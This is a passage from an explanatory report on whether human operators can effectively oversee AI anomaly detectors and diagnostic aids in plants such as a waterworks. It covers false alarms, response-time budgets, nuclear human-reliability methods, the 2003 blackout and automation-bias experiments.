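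False alarms can also lead people to ignore alerts. In *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), three interviewees from industrial companies ignored automated emails about possible anomalies because of false positives. An alarm on a control-room screen is harder to ignore than an email, so the finding may not carry over fully. But an operator at the waterworks who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 584 times out of 585, while missing every fault that the detector catches. The alarm log might not show that the operator was doing this, since acknowledging an alarm takes one click whether or not anyone has checked the process.

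Network alarms create similar work for security analysts. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) lists an "overwhelming number of false alarms" among the challenges in security operations centres, the teams that monitor company networks.

### Explanations that point to a sensor

If false alarms are unavoidable, a detector could at least help the operator check each one quickly. An alarm that identifies the dosing concentration as the odd reading is easier to investigate than one that indicates only that the plant is abnormal. Engineers call this attribution, and the simplest version ranks the sensors and actuators by prediction error.

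Earlier research looked promising. In one study, the largest errors pointed to the right place in eight of ten SWaT attacks, but the dataset contains 32. Fung and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more widely, using real attacks on SWaT and WADI and simulated anomalies in a chemical plant. With neural networks, the manipulated sensor or actuator ranked first in only 24% to 39% of the detected cases and fell outside the top ten in 28% to 34%. Two statistical detectors did worse, ranking it first in 8% and 18% of cases.

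Part of the reason is that a disturbance spreads. By the time the total error crosses the threshold, controllers and equipment downstream have reacted to the false reading, and their values look abnormal too. If the alarm comes very early, the input still consists mostly of normal data. More elaborate methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to the alarm, did no better than the simple list when applied at the moment of detection. They did better with data that began exactly when the anomaly did, but control room operators don't know when an anomaly began.

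Combining several methods worked best, particularly 25 to 50 seconds after detection. That delay would fit within the waterworks' 20 minutes. The elaborate methods were most accurate for actuators with a continuous range, such as a variable-speed dosing pump, and least accurate for those that only switch on or off.

The seven survey participants rated, from 1 to 5, how useful such lists would be during an attack. A list of ten items scored 4.29 if it omitted the right one in 5% of attacks and 1.57 if it did so in 40%. The researchers later found that the survey's high error rates roughly matched those of simple ranking with one of the neural networks on SWaT. At those rates, participants scored every shortened list below a plain list of all 34 sensors and actuators, which got 2.43. The best combined method roughly matched the survey's medium error rates, at which a list of ten scored 2.86.

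A wrong explanation may be worse than none if it sends the operator to a healthy pump while the dose continues to fall. The survey measured opinions, though, and did not time anyone diagnosing a fault. The elaborate methods identified the manipulated item about as well in attacks the detector missed as in those it caught, which suggests that an engineer could use them to investigate an incident afterwards, when there is less time pressure.

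### How many alarms an operator can handle

Control rooms had too many alarms long before machine learning. The usual expectations for alarms come from the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Siemens (2021) explains in a white paper on the standard that a plant should not configure an alarm if the operator doesn't need to respond to it.

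It is debatable whether an anomaly detector's output meets that definition. Almost none of the waterworks' 526 false alarms require a change to the process, but the operator has to investigate each one to find that out. The utility could send the detector's alarms to an engineer's daily report instead, but the engineer would then see a real dosing fault too late.

The familiar benchmarks count alarms per operator. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, one alarm every ten minutes (about 150 a day) is likely to be acceptable, and two every ten minutes (about 300 a day) is the "maximum manageable". The reasoning is that an operator has to notice each alarm, investigate it, decide what to do, act and then check that the action worked. A typical set of targets, published by the control-system supplier Emerson, also limits bursts to ten alarms in ten minutes, a limit that should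 be exceeded in fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods. Chemical Engineering notes that plants base such targets on the three documents and often copy them directly.

Many plants far exceed these figures. The software company Octave reports in *Taming the wild alarm system* that 10,000 to 20,000 alarms a day are common in systems that nobody has tried to improve. Octave has a commercial interest in the problem, but even a tenth of those alarms would be several times the manageable maximum.

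One detector with 526 false alarms a year adds about 1.4 a day, less than 1% of the acceptable load. The waterworks could therefore meet the benchmark easily even if 584 of every 585 detector alarms were false, because the benchmark only tests whether operators have time to look at their alarms. The load becomes a problem if the utility installs many detectors. A hundred detectors, each monitoring one pump or filter and scoring once a minute with the same false alarm rate, would produce about 144 false alarms a day, which is almost the whole acceptable load before counting any ordinary alarms.

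Averages are also a poor guide to alarm load during a real fault. A single failure can push many readings past their limits at once, so a fault is likely to cause an overloaded ten-minute period, and a limit of 1% on such periods still permits about 525 of them a year.

After the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, the UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), concluded in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that an excessive number of alarms had made the operators' response to the emergency less effective. The report also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down as contributing factors, so the accident can't show how much difference fewer alarms would have made.

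HSE also found that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and that the operators' screens gave no overview of the process. An anomaly detector that compared valve positions with flows might well have flagged the contradiction, but its alarm would have reached the same operators among all the other alarms.

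## How much time operators have and how long they take

An operator who reads an alarm correctly can still act too late. The waterworks operator has less than the 20 minutes of process safety time to think, because the detector, the equipment and the water each use up part of it.

### The time budget

Within the process safety time, the detector has to raise an alarm; the operator has to notice it, diagnose the fault and decide what to do; someone has to carry out the decision; and the process has to react.

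Suppose the detector takes two minutes to raise the alarm, switching to the standby pump takes two, and the chemical concentration takes another three to return to its safe range. The available time, in which the operator must notice, diagnose and decide, is then 20 − 2 − 2 − 3 = 13 minutes.

The utility can measure most of these figures without involving an operator's judgment. Engineers can replay recorded faults through the detector, time the pump changeover, and make a small, safe change in the dose to see how quickly the concentration changes. The figures vary by site. If the standby pump stood at an unstaffed station ten minutes' drive away, the action would take 12 minutes instead of two, and the available time would fall from 13 minutes to three.

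### Why an average response time proves little

An operator looking at the dosing screen may respond within two minutes, while one dealing with a burst main may take 20. Response times can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so a few very slow responses stretch the distribution toward longer times. The lognormal distribution has this shape. If response times are lognormal, their logarithms follow the ordinary bell curve.

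Suppose the waterworks' operators have a median response time of 5 minutes, with a log standard deviation (the standard deviation of those logarithms) of 0.8. About two thirds of their responses then take between 2.2 and 11 minutes. The probability of a late response is:

P(late) = 1 − Φ( ln(A / m) / s )

Here A is the available time, m is the median response time, s is the log standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The logarithm of 13/5 is 0.956, and dividing it by 0.8 gives 1.19. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.19 about 12% of the time, so the operator is late for about 12% of the faults the detector catches.

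The utility needs to know how often responses are slow as well as how long they take on average. The average response time in this example is 6.9 minutes, a little over half the available time, and a manager who saw just that figure would probably conclude that operators had plenty of time. The manager also couldn't distinguish this crew from one with the same average and a log standard deviation of 0.3, which would be late in only about 1% of cases.

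| Change at the waterworks | Available time | Median response | Log standard deviation | Late responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 min | 5 min | 0.8 | 12% |
| Detection one minute faster | 14 min | 5 min | 0.8 | 10% |
| Detection five minutes slower | 8 min | 5 min | 0.8 | 28% |
| Median response halved | 13 min | 2.5 min | 0.8 | 2% |
| Spread of responses halved | 13 min | 5 min | 0.4 | 1% |

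A slow detector makes late responses much more likely, but speeding up a fairly quick one reduces them only slightly. Doing so by lowering the alarm threshold could even make late responses more common, because it causes more false alarms, which may slow operators down. The probability of a late response depends on the ratio of available time to median response time, so if the false alarms added about 23 seconds to the median, they would cancel the benefit of the minute gained. At this plant, preventing the slowest responses would help more than a better detector, perhaps by having a second person take the alarm when the operator is busy.

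With the original spread in response times, keeping late responses to 1% of cases would require 32 minutes of available time, which is longer than the whole process safety time. To reach 1%, a utility would have to make responses much faster or more consistent, slow the process down (for instance with a larger tank between the dosing point and the outlet), or install an automatic safeguard.

The formula covers only operators who investigate the alarm. After hundreds of false alarms, some may dismiss it, and a dismissed alarm has no response time to record. The formula also doesn't distinguish right decisions from wrong ones, so 88% is the most this crew could achieve on the faults the detector catches.

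### Timing nuclear crews in simulators

Much of the measured evidence on response times comes from nuclear power, where full-scale simulators let researchers stage rare accidents. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) reported initial exercises on a simulator of a boiling water reactor, a common reactor type. In 1990 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body, ran a programme with real operating crews and 40 accident scenarios, recording when crews acted and which steps they took.

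Kohlhepp (2005), a thesis on how analysts estimate human error, says researchers needed simulators because errors in real plants are too rare for anyone to collect a meaningful sample in a reasonable time. But Kohlhepp considers the 1990 results a small collection that is in no way representative of all accidents or operator actions, even within nuclear power.

EPRI used the data to adjust a method called HCR/ORE, short for Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reactor Experiments. The method estimates the probability that a whole crew will respond within the time available. The calculation is essentially the one in the waterworks example, using a lognormal distribution of response times with a median and a spread. Analysts take the median from simulator runs where they can, and otherwise from interviews or their own judgment.

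Human reliability analysis, the field that produces such estimates, has other ways to account for time:

- ASEP, a shortened version of an earlier nuclear handbook, splits the time available into a part for diagnosis and a part for physical action. It assumes that a crew that fails to diagnose the fault in time will suffer core damage.
- SPAR-H starts from a standard error probability and multiplies it up or down for conditions such as time pressure, stress and the quality of procedures. It sorts available time into a few broad categories, so it could easily miss the effect of a detector that is a minute or two slower.
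- IDHEAS treats both the time available and the time needed as uncertain, and calculates the probability that the second exceeds the first. It estimates separately the probability that people misunderstand the situation or act wrongly even when they have enough time.

IDHEAS seems the best fit for a plant with an anomaly detector, because detection time varies from fault to fault and a fast response can still be wrong. However, its results depend on the times an analyst enters.

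Kohlhepp gives good reasons for caution about those inputs. Analysts estimated how long actions would take, then watched crews in a simulator and found that their estimates were often wrong. Crews struggled with some scenarios that analysts had expected to be routine, and handled some complex ones without error. Small differences in the inputs sometimes changed the final error probability by several orders of magnitude. At the waterworks, an expert who estimated a median response time of 5 minutes when the true median was 8 would predict that 12% of responses would be late, instead of 27%.

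### How far the nuclear data transfer

The general pattern probably applies to the utility too. Operators anywhere will sometimes be distracted, pursue a wrong explanation or wait for a colleague, so the utility should expect some responses to take much longer than most and look for them.

The times themselves are much less likely to transfer. Nuclear operators work in crews, train regularly on simulators and follow detailed emergency procedures, while a waterworks may have one person on the night shift. Nuclear crews in an exercise also know that something is about to go wrong, whereas the waterworks operator has seen hundreds of false alarms since the last real fault.

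The alarms differ too. A conventional alarm might indicate that the water level in a vessel has fallen below a limit, and the crew then follows a procedure. After an anomaly detector's alarm, the operator first has to find out whether anything is wrong. That extra work should lengthen the median response time and may widen the spread, because some anomalies are more obvious than others.

In *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, Yang and colleagues examined a situation closer to the night shift, in which one person ran a simplified nuclear simulator by following procedures. They broke control-room work into small tasks and studied the distribution of times for each. A utility could use this approach to estimate how long a new alarm procedure would take, by adding up the times for checking a reading, comparing it with another and operating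 a control. The method works best when the steps are known in advance, so it would be less useful for estimating how long an operator might puzzle over an unexplained anomaly.

None of these measurements comes from a waterworks, refinery or grid control centre, and none involves an AI detector. They can help a utility decide what to measure, but it has to get the median and spread from its own operators.

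### The US nuclear regulator's time margin

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to decide when to accept a person's action as a safeguard. Some nuclear plants wanted to rely on staff to operate valves, breakers and pumps by hand during a fire, in place of the fire barriers or separation that the rules otherwise required. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) explains how NRC staff should judge these requests.

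The guide calls an action feasible if someone can complete it in time, and one success in three attempts is enough to show this. It calls an action reliable only if different crews can repeat it in time with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions. The waterworks operator's response is clearly feasible at 88%, but a utility would struggle to call it reliable when about one response in nine is late.

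To show that an action is reliable, the plant draws up a timeline that starts at the first sign of fire. The plant adds up the time a real crew took in a demonstration to diagnose the problem and carry out the action, plus a margin. The total must not exceed the time before the harm becomes unavoidable. The margin covers what a demonstration leaves out, such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff valve wheel, a broken radio, or a slower crew.

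The NRC found no data it could use directly to calculate the margin, so in 2004 it brought together six experts in fields including plant operations, fire risk and human factors. They considered example scenarios and estimated how much time each complication would add. The results suggested a factor of two, so an action that took 15 minutes in a demonstration would need 30 minutes available. The NRC later abandoned the rule this work was meant to support, but it kept the panel's reasoning as an appendix and cautioned that analysts need not always show a factor of two.

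Applying the factor to the waterworks means using the full 18 minutes from the alarm to the harm, because that is how the NRC counts available time, rather than the 13 left for noticing, diagnosing and deciding. A typical operator takes 5 minutes to respond and 2 to act, and the process needs 3 more. Doubling all 10 minutes gives 20, which is too long. If the utility doubles only the operator's 7 minutes, arguing that the water behaves the same whoever is on shift, the total is 17 and the plant passes.

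Operators are late in 12% of cases either way, so a pass would prove less than it appears to. A factor of two protects against delay only if response times are fairly consistent. If the available time is exactly twice the median response time, a log standard deviation of 0.8 makes 19% of responses late. The log standard deviation would have to be about 0.3 to reduce that to 1%, which the expert panel discussed as an example of a low failure probability. The demonstration crew may also be faster than most. If it responded in 3 minutes, the utility would double that time instead of the longer time a typical crew needs.

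The NRC's guide is more useful for its method than for its multiplier. It requires plants to estimate the time available under the conditions that leave people the least time. At the waterworks, those conditions probably occur at peak demand, when water passes through the plant fastest. If unsafe water then left after 16 minutes instead of 20, the operator would have 9 minutes and would be late in 23% of cases, which a calculation based on average flow would not show.

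The guide also asks for more rigorous analysis when people have tens of minutes at most and the action isn't straightforward. The NRC accepts that a simple pass-or-fail calculation may not be possible in such cases. Plants may need to repeat their demonstrations periodically if staff have to interpret many alarms or the situation could be ambiguous. Anomaly alarms tend to create ambiguity, so the NRC's more demanding criteria would be the relevant ones for the waterworks.

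A utility would also need to keep its times up to date, since a retrained detector or a new screen layout can change them. The American Nuclear Society's standard for this kind of record, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate, track and document the time limits on manual actions.

### When security staff see the alarm first

If an intruder changes the dose, the first alarm may go to a security analyst, and the operator can't begin to respond until the analyst has investigated it and called the control room.

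Suppose the network detector raises its alarm two minutes after the intruder changes the dose, and the analyst takes five minutes to hand the alarm over to the operator. The operator then has eight minutes left and is late in 28% of cases, the same as if the detector had been five minutes slower. If the handover takes ten minutes, the operator has three minutes left and is late in 74% of cases.

An intruder may spend days exploring a network before tampering with the dosing, and an analyst who notices during that period has far more than 20 minutes to respond. Most of the security industry's published figures measure how quickly organisations discover and contain an intrusion, not how quickly an individual operator responds to an alarm.

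The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, surveys industrial security staff every year. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports answers from 330 people, 22% of whose organisations (roughly 70) had suffered an incident in the previous year. These organisations detected 27% of incidents within six hours and another 22% within a day. They contained 65% within a day of detection. Detection took over a year for 2% of incidents, and respondents didn't know how long it had taken for 13%.

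The 2026 survey of 696 respondents found that 41% of incidents were detected within 24 hours, according to Zorz (2026) in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. Zorz describes this as a fall from "more than half" in both 2024 and 2025, but SANS's own figure for 2025 was 49%. SecurityWeek's *Organizations Faster at Detecting OT Incidents, but Response Still Lacking* gives roughly 60% for 2024. Detection has slowed two years in a row if the three surveys are comparable, but they may not be, because the respondents change each year and report on their own organisations from memory.

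Dragos, a company that sells monitoring for industrial networks, reports much longer times. Its press release says that organisations with comprehensive visibility of their OT detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 days across the industry (Dragos, 2026). Dragos also calls the 42 days "dwell time", which usually means how long an intruder stays undetected, so it isn't clear whether the period ends at detection or containment. Dragos presents the gap as proof that better monitoring leads to a better response. But companies that can afford comprehensive monitoring may also have more staff and better plans, and Dragos has a commercial interest in the comparison.

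The fastest category in the SANS survey, under six hours, could be 18 times as long as the waterworks' process safety time. A utility in that category could therefore still fail to stop a wrong dose, so it probably shouldn't count on its security team to catch intruders before they affect the process.

### Who calls whom

The handover can also go the other way, when an operator notices the first sign of an attack. In 2025, 30% of the incidents that Dragos helped clients investigate began with operational problems the plant could not explain, according to Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of its annual review. The review also found that 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for when an operational anomaly should trigger a cyber investigation. These figures come from the company's own cases, exercises and assessments, so they are more representative of its clients than of industry as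 a whole.

An operator without such criteria has to decide whether an odd reading means a worn pump, a colleague's mistake or an intruder. But the operator may be able to stop the harm without knowing the cause. The NRC's guide separates reactive actions, which need a diagnosis, from preventive ones, which staff take as soon as they know there is a fire. The waterworks could adopt a similar rule. If either detector flagged the dosing controller, the operator would immediately switch to the standby pump under local control, and staff would investigate afterwards. This would remove most of the diagnosis time. But every false alarm would also cause a changeover, so the rule makes sense only if the changeover is safe and false alarms are reasonably rare.

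Sending network alarms about critical controllers to the analyst and the operator at the same time would save the minutes spent on the phone. The operator would then receive some alarms they can't interpret, which is another reason to agree on a simple first step in advance.

Few organisations seem to practise the handover with everyone involved. Security leaders in the 2026 SANS survey said their exercises required the company's IT security staff in 83% of cases, but plant managers and frontline engineers and operators in only 58% (Zorz). SANS warns that its sample of leaders was small. Christopher, who also wrote the 2026 report, told Muncaster that what happens after the alarm "comes down to rehearsal" (*OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, 2026). For the waterworks, a useful rehearsal would start the clock when the network alarm appears and stop it when the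 standby pump is running, so that the measured time includes the telephone call.

### Processes too fast for people

A short circuit on a high-voltage power line can damage equipment and destabilise the grid in a fraction of a second. Protective relays monitor current and voltage, and when they detect a fault, they trigger circuit breakers to disconnect the line, typically within about a tenth of a second. That is too little time for an operator to read an alarm, let alone approve the disconnection.

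People still control how the relays behave, but before and after the event. Engineers calculate the current at which each relay should act and how long it should wait, then test the relay with simulated faults. After a disconnection, they compare the recorded currents with what the relay did, and change its settings if it acted wrongly.

AI that acts quickly needs the same kind of oversight. Suppose the waterworks lets an AI model adjust the dosing pump every few seconds. Engineers could program the controller to reject any command outside a fixed dose range. They could also specify when it must reject all of the model's commands, for instance if two concentration sensors disagree. To test this, they would send the controller wrong commands and check that it rejects them, so the result wouldn't depend on the operator's reaction time.

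A short veto period can leave an operator formally in charge with no real chance to intervene. If judging the AI's proposal takes as long as diagnosing a dosing fault, an operator with a 30-second veto would decide in time in only about 1 in 500 cases. A veto this short is realistic only if the operator can judge the proposal at a glance.

More plants may soon face this problem. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, writes that manufacturers, electricity grids and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some companies are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, argues that many organisations lack the records to work out what happened when something goes wrong. In its assessments, Dragos found adequate monitoring of OT networks only 46% of the time. The company points out that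 control commands leave no trace on the network unless something records them as they pass. Without those records, engineers can't review the AI's actions afterwards, and the only human oversight left is the limits set beforehand.

Even with good records, the timing of the review matters. A model that adjusts the dose every ten seconds makes 8,640 adjustments between daily reviews. If the dose drifts to the edge of its permitted range just after a review, it could stay there for a day, so engineers have to choose limits that keep the water safe for that long.

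## Whether people catch the AI's mistakes

Operators can respond on time and still do the wrong thing. If the waterworks operator accepts a mistaken explanation of an alarm within five minutes and replaces a working sensor, the records will show a fast response, but unsafe water will still leave the plant.

### Mistakes the operator has to catch

When the detector misses a dosing fault, it raises no alarm, and the operator has to notice the falling dose on the ordinary screens. This would happen at the waterworks about once in ten years if there were one dosing fault a year and the detector caught 90% of them, so many operators would never experience it. False alarms are far more common, and the operator has to recognise them as false.

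An AI that does more than raise alarms can make other mistakes. Suppose the waterworks adds a diagnostic aid, which names the likely cause of each alarm and suggests a response. The aid might misdiagnose a worn pump as a faulty concentration sensor. It might also diagnose the problem correctly but recommend a harmful response, such as switching to a standby pump that technicians have taken apart for maintenance.

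Automation bias can cause what psychologists call omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because an automated aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which someone follows the aid's wrong advice.

### Ability to spot errors and readiness to act

An operator may let a wrong diagnosis through because it looked right, or because it looked doubtful but not doubtful enough to reject. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to separate these explanations. In this theory, sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of an error the overseer needs before intervening.

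In the standard version of the theory, every output gives the operator some impression of how wrong it looks. For right outputs these impressions follow a bell curve. For wrong outputs they follow a second bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, k, is a point on the same scale, measured from the peak for right outputs, and the operator rejects everything above it. With Φ as in the response-time formula:

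Share of wrong outputs rejected = Φ(d′ − k)

Share of right outputs rejected = Φ(−k)

Suppose three crews each judge 100 wrong and 100 right diagnoses in a test.

| Crew | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (k) | Wrong diagnoses rejected | Right diagnoses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 84 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 84 | 50 |

An auditor who counted only the wrong diagnoses each crew caught would rate A and C equally, although C also rejects half of the correct ones. Crew B catches far fewer wrong diagnoses than A but is just as able to recognise them. Clearer screens or better knowledge of the process might help C. For B, the utility should look for what makes operators hesitate, such as the override reports that Sterz and colleagues warn about.

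The best criterion depends on how often the aid is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 1% of diagnoses are wrong, only about one in 20 of crew A's rejections is justified, compared with nearly one in five of crew B's. At that error rate, crew A does less harm overall only if accepting a wrong diagnosis is at least 40 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may well be true when accepting a wrong diagnosis can lead to unsafe water and rejecting a right one leads to a few minutes of extra checking. But operators see the wasted checks every week and the unsafe water almost never, so a crew that starts out like A could easily come to behave like B.

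People can also trust an AI too little. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human predictions even after seeing that an algorithm is more accurate. It concludes that no general assessment of how reliable human overseers are is currently available. A plant therefore has to measure its own operators' sensitivity and criterion.

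### Following a wrong diagnosis

Much of the evidence closest to a plant control room comes from experiments that psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran with a simulation called AutoCAMS. These experiments belong to the older research on automated aids, in which researchers decided in advance when the aid would be right or wrong.

Participants supervise the life-support system of a space capsule, which automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. When a valve or sensor fails, they have to identify the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair takes. They also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appears, so they can't give the fault their full attention. The readings they need for a diagnosis stay hidden until they click them,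 which lets the researchers log what each person checked.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students on the simulation and split them into four groups of 14. One group worked unaided. The other three had an aid that diagnosed each fault. For one of these groups the aid also listed the necessary actions, and for another it carried them out once the participant agreed. The researchers told the aided groups that the aid was not perfectly reliable and that they should check its diagnoses.

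The aid was then right 18 times in a row. It misdiagnosed the next fault, and 18 of the 42 aided participants followed its diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 unaided participants diagnosed the same fault correctly. The share who followed the wrong diagnosis ranged from 36% to 50% across the three kinds of aid, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

When the aid was right, aided participants diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly, compared with 91% for the unaided group, and they were faster. If the aid adds 9 percentage points when it is right and subtracts 36 when it is wrong, it would increase the number of correct diagnoses as long as it was wrong on fewer than about one in five faults. A plant owner could therefore truthfully report that operators do better with the AI, even though they miss more than 40% of its mistakes. The calculation treats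 all diagnoses as equally important, which they are not if the aid tends to fail on rare and dangerous faults.

Logs of what participants checked show that 11 of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to detect the error. This is the most troubling result for anyone who hopes to prove oversight from records. Participants who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that those who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in.

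They tested this in a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven participants had accepted it, and five of those had opened all the necessary readings. Four of the five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. So even if the waterworks' logs show that an operator opened the right screens before accepting a diagnosis, the operator may not have checked it.

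The share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis in previous AutoCAMS experiments ranged from 20% to 75%, according to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier conference report by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same 88 students. A utility could not responsibly apply any one number from that range to its own operators.

### Advice on what to do

Wrong advice about actions may be harder to resist than a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder, who tested pilots' responses to ice on the wings or tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was accurate, but did worse than with no aid when it was inaccurate, even though the way the aircraft felt contradicted the information. Their performance dropped more with the aid that recommended actions. A later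 study of military command decisions also found that performance dropped most when the aid recommended one specific decision.

The AutoCAMS results don't fully agree, since aids that recommended or carried out actions led to no more errors than one that only gave a diagnosis. But participants whose aid carried out the repair accepted a correct diagnosis in about 21 seconds, compared with about 28 in the other aided groups. For the most complex faults, they also skipped more of the necessary checks, usually the ones that required them to operate something and watch the result. At the waterworks, the equivalent check would be to change the pump speed briefly and see whether the concentration changes with it, which is probably the best way to tell a worn pump from a bad sensor.

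A veto might encourage more checking. In another AutoCAMS study that Manzey and colleagues discuss, participants spent longer checking when the aid acted automatically unless they vetoed it than when it left the actions to them. But the veto group had a fixed period in which to check, while the other group could save time by acting at once, so the difference may be due more to time pressure than to the veto.

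### Faults without an alarm

A person who checks every diagnosis may still not watch the process when there is no alarm. The Berlin psychologists Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 23 engineering students who supervised AutoCAMS for 100 minutes (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). All the students had heard that the aid might fail. About half had also seen it fail in training, when it gave no alarm for two of ten faults.

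In the main session, the aid flagged the first nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the participants who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. The latter group had also looked at more readings while nothing seemed wrong, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

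The aid missed another fault later in the session, and only 22% of the warned-only group overlooked it. They had apparently learned from experiencing a real failure, after a warning alone had not been enough. The groups were very small, so the exact percentages mean little, but a difference between 80% and 18% is hard to dismiss.

### The August 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, control room operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, lost their alarms without knowing it. The alarm software that failed was a conventional system with no AI. The official US–Canadian investigation reconstructed what happened that afternoon.

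| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 pm | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working and gives no sign of it |
| 3:05 pm | A high-voltage line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 3:32 pm | A second line does the same |
| 3:41 pm | A third line does the same |
| 3:42 pm | Control room staff discuss the alarm failure with the IT department, the first such conversation on record |
| 4:06 pm | Another major line disconnects, and the failures begin to spread across the region |
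| 4:13 pm | The spread is largely over, and about 50 million people have lost power |

The operators took 88 minutes to realise that their alarms weren't working. Neighbouring grid organisations telephoned during that time about signs of trouble, but the operators didn't grasp how serious the situation was. Investigators also blamed overgrown trees and failures at the organisation that was supposed to monitor the wider region, so working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. But they would have given the operators about an hour to respond after the first line failed, before the problem spread.

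When the screen shows no alarms, the process may be normal, the detector may have missed a fault, or the detector may have stopped. The waterworks can cheaply guard against the last possibility with a separate device that raises an alarm whenever a minute passes without a new score. That device won't catch a fault that the detector scores as normal. To catch such a fault, the operator needs a reason to check the process without an alarm, such as a fixed routine of comparing the dose with a second instrument.

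Gaube and colleagues say successful monitoring requires having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio lacked much of the information and misjudged some of what they were told by telephone. In Manzey and colleagues' first AutoCAMS experiment, in Berlin, most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had the information on their screens but misread it. Better displays would probably have helped the operators more than the students.

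### What practice with failures changes

The 88-student experiment also tested whether seeing one wrong diagnosis helps people catch the next. Half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid was wrong at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the other 44. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in between made no significant difference.

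The early failure reduced participants' trust in the aid. Their trust slowly recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but their checking did not decline. Over the four half-hour blocks of the longer session, participants who experienced an early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for those who did not. This is encouraging for training, because a plant would presumably want operators who trust a good detector and still check it.

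However, practice with an aid's failures seems to help people catch only the kind of failure they have met. At the end of Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of participants followed it. Those who had practised with missed faults did no better than those who had not. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them monitor more closely when there was no alarm.

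Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge the reliability of each function separately, even when one device performs them all. At the waterworks, then, drills in which the AI misses dosing faults would not prepare operators for bad advice about the standby pump. A crew's good score on one kind of mistake is also weak evidence that it will catch the others, so a test has to include each kind that the AI can make.

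In the 88-student experiment, practice cut the share of people who followed the wrong diagnosis by about three quarters, but not to zero. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a well-known review, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is compatible with the experiment if "prevent" means "eliminate". The review also concludes that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, which is a reason not to assume that experienced operators would do much better than students.

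Telling people that the AI can be wrong is easier than letting them experience its errors, but seems to achieve less. Warnings do make people less likely to adopt an AI's mistakes, according to a paper on human acquisition of AI bias whose title begins *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Yet every aided participant in the AutoCAMS experiments had received a warning, including the 80% who overlooked the first fault without an alarm. The EU AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias would therefore be a weak safeguard if a utility met it with a slide in a training course.

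### An AI that gradually gets worse

In AutoCAMS, the aid usually worked perfectly until it suddenly failed. A machine-learning detector may instead become less accurate over weeks as pumps wear and sensors drift. A recent medical experiment examined a gradual decline, but compressed it into one session.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI also classified each one. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then set it to be correct on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also mismatched the sound and the picture of the heartbeat as an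 extra clue that something was wrong.

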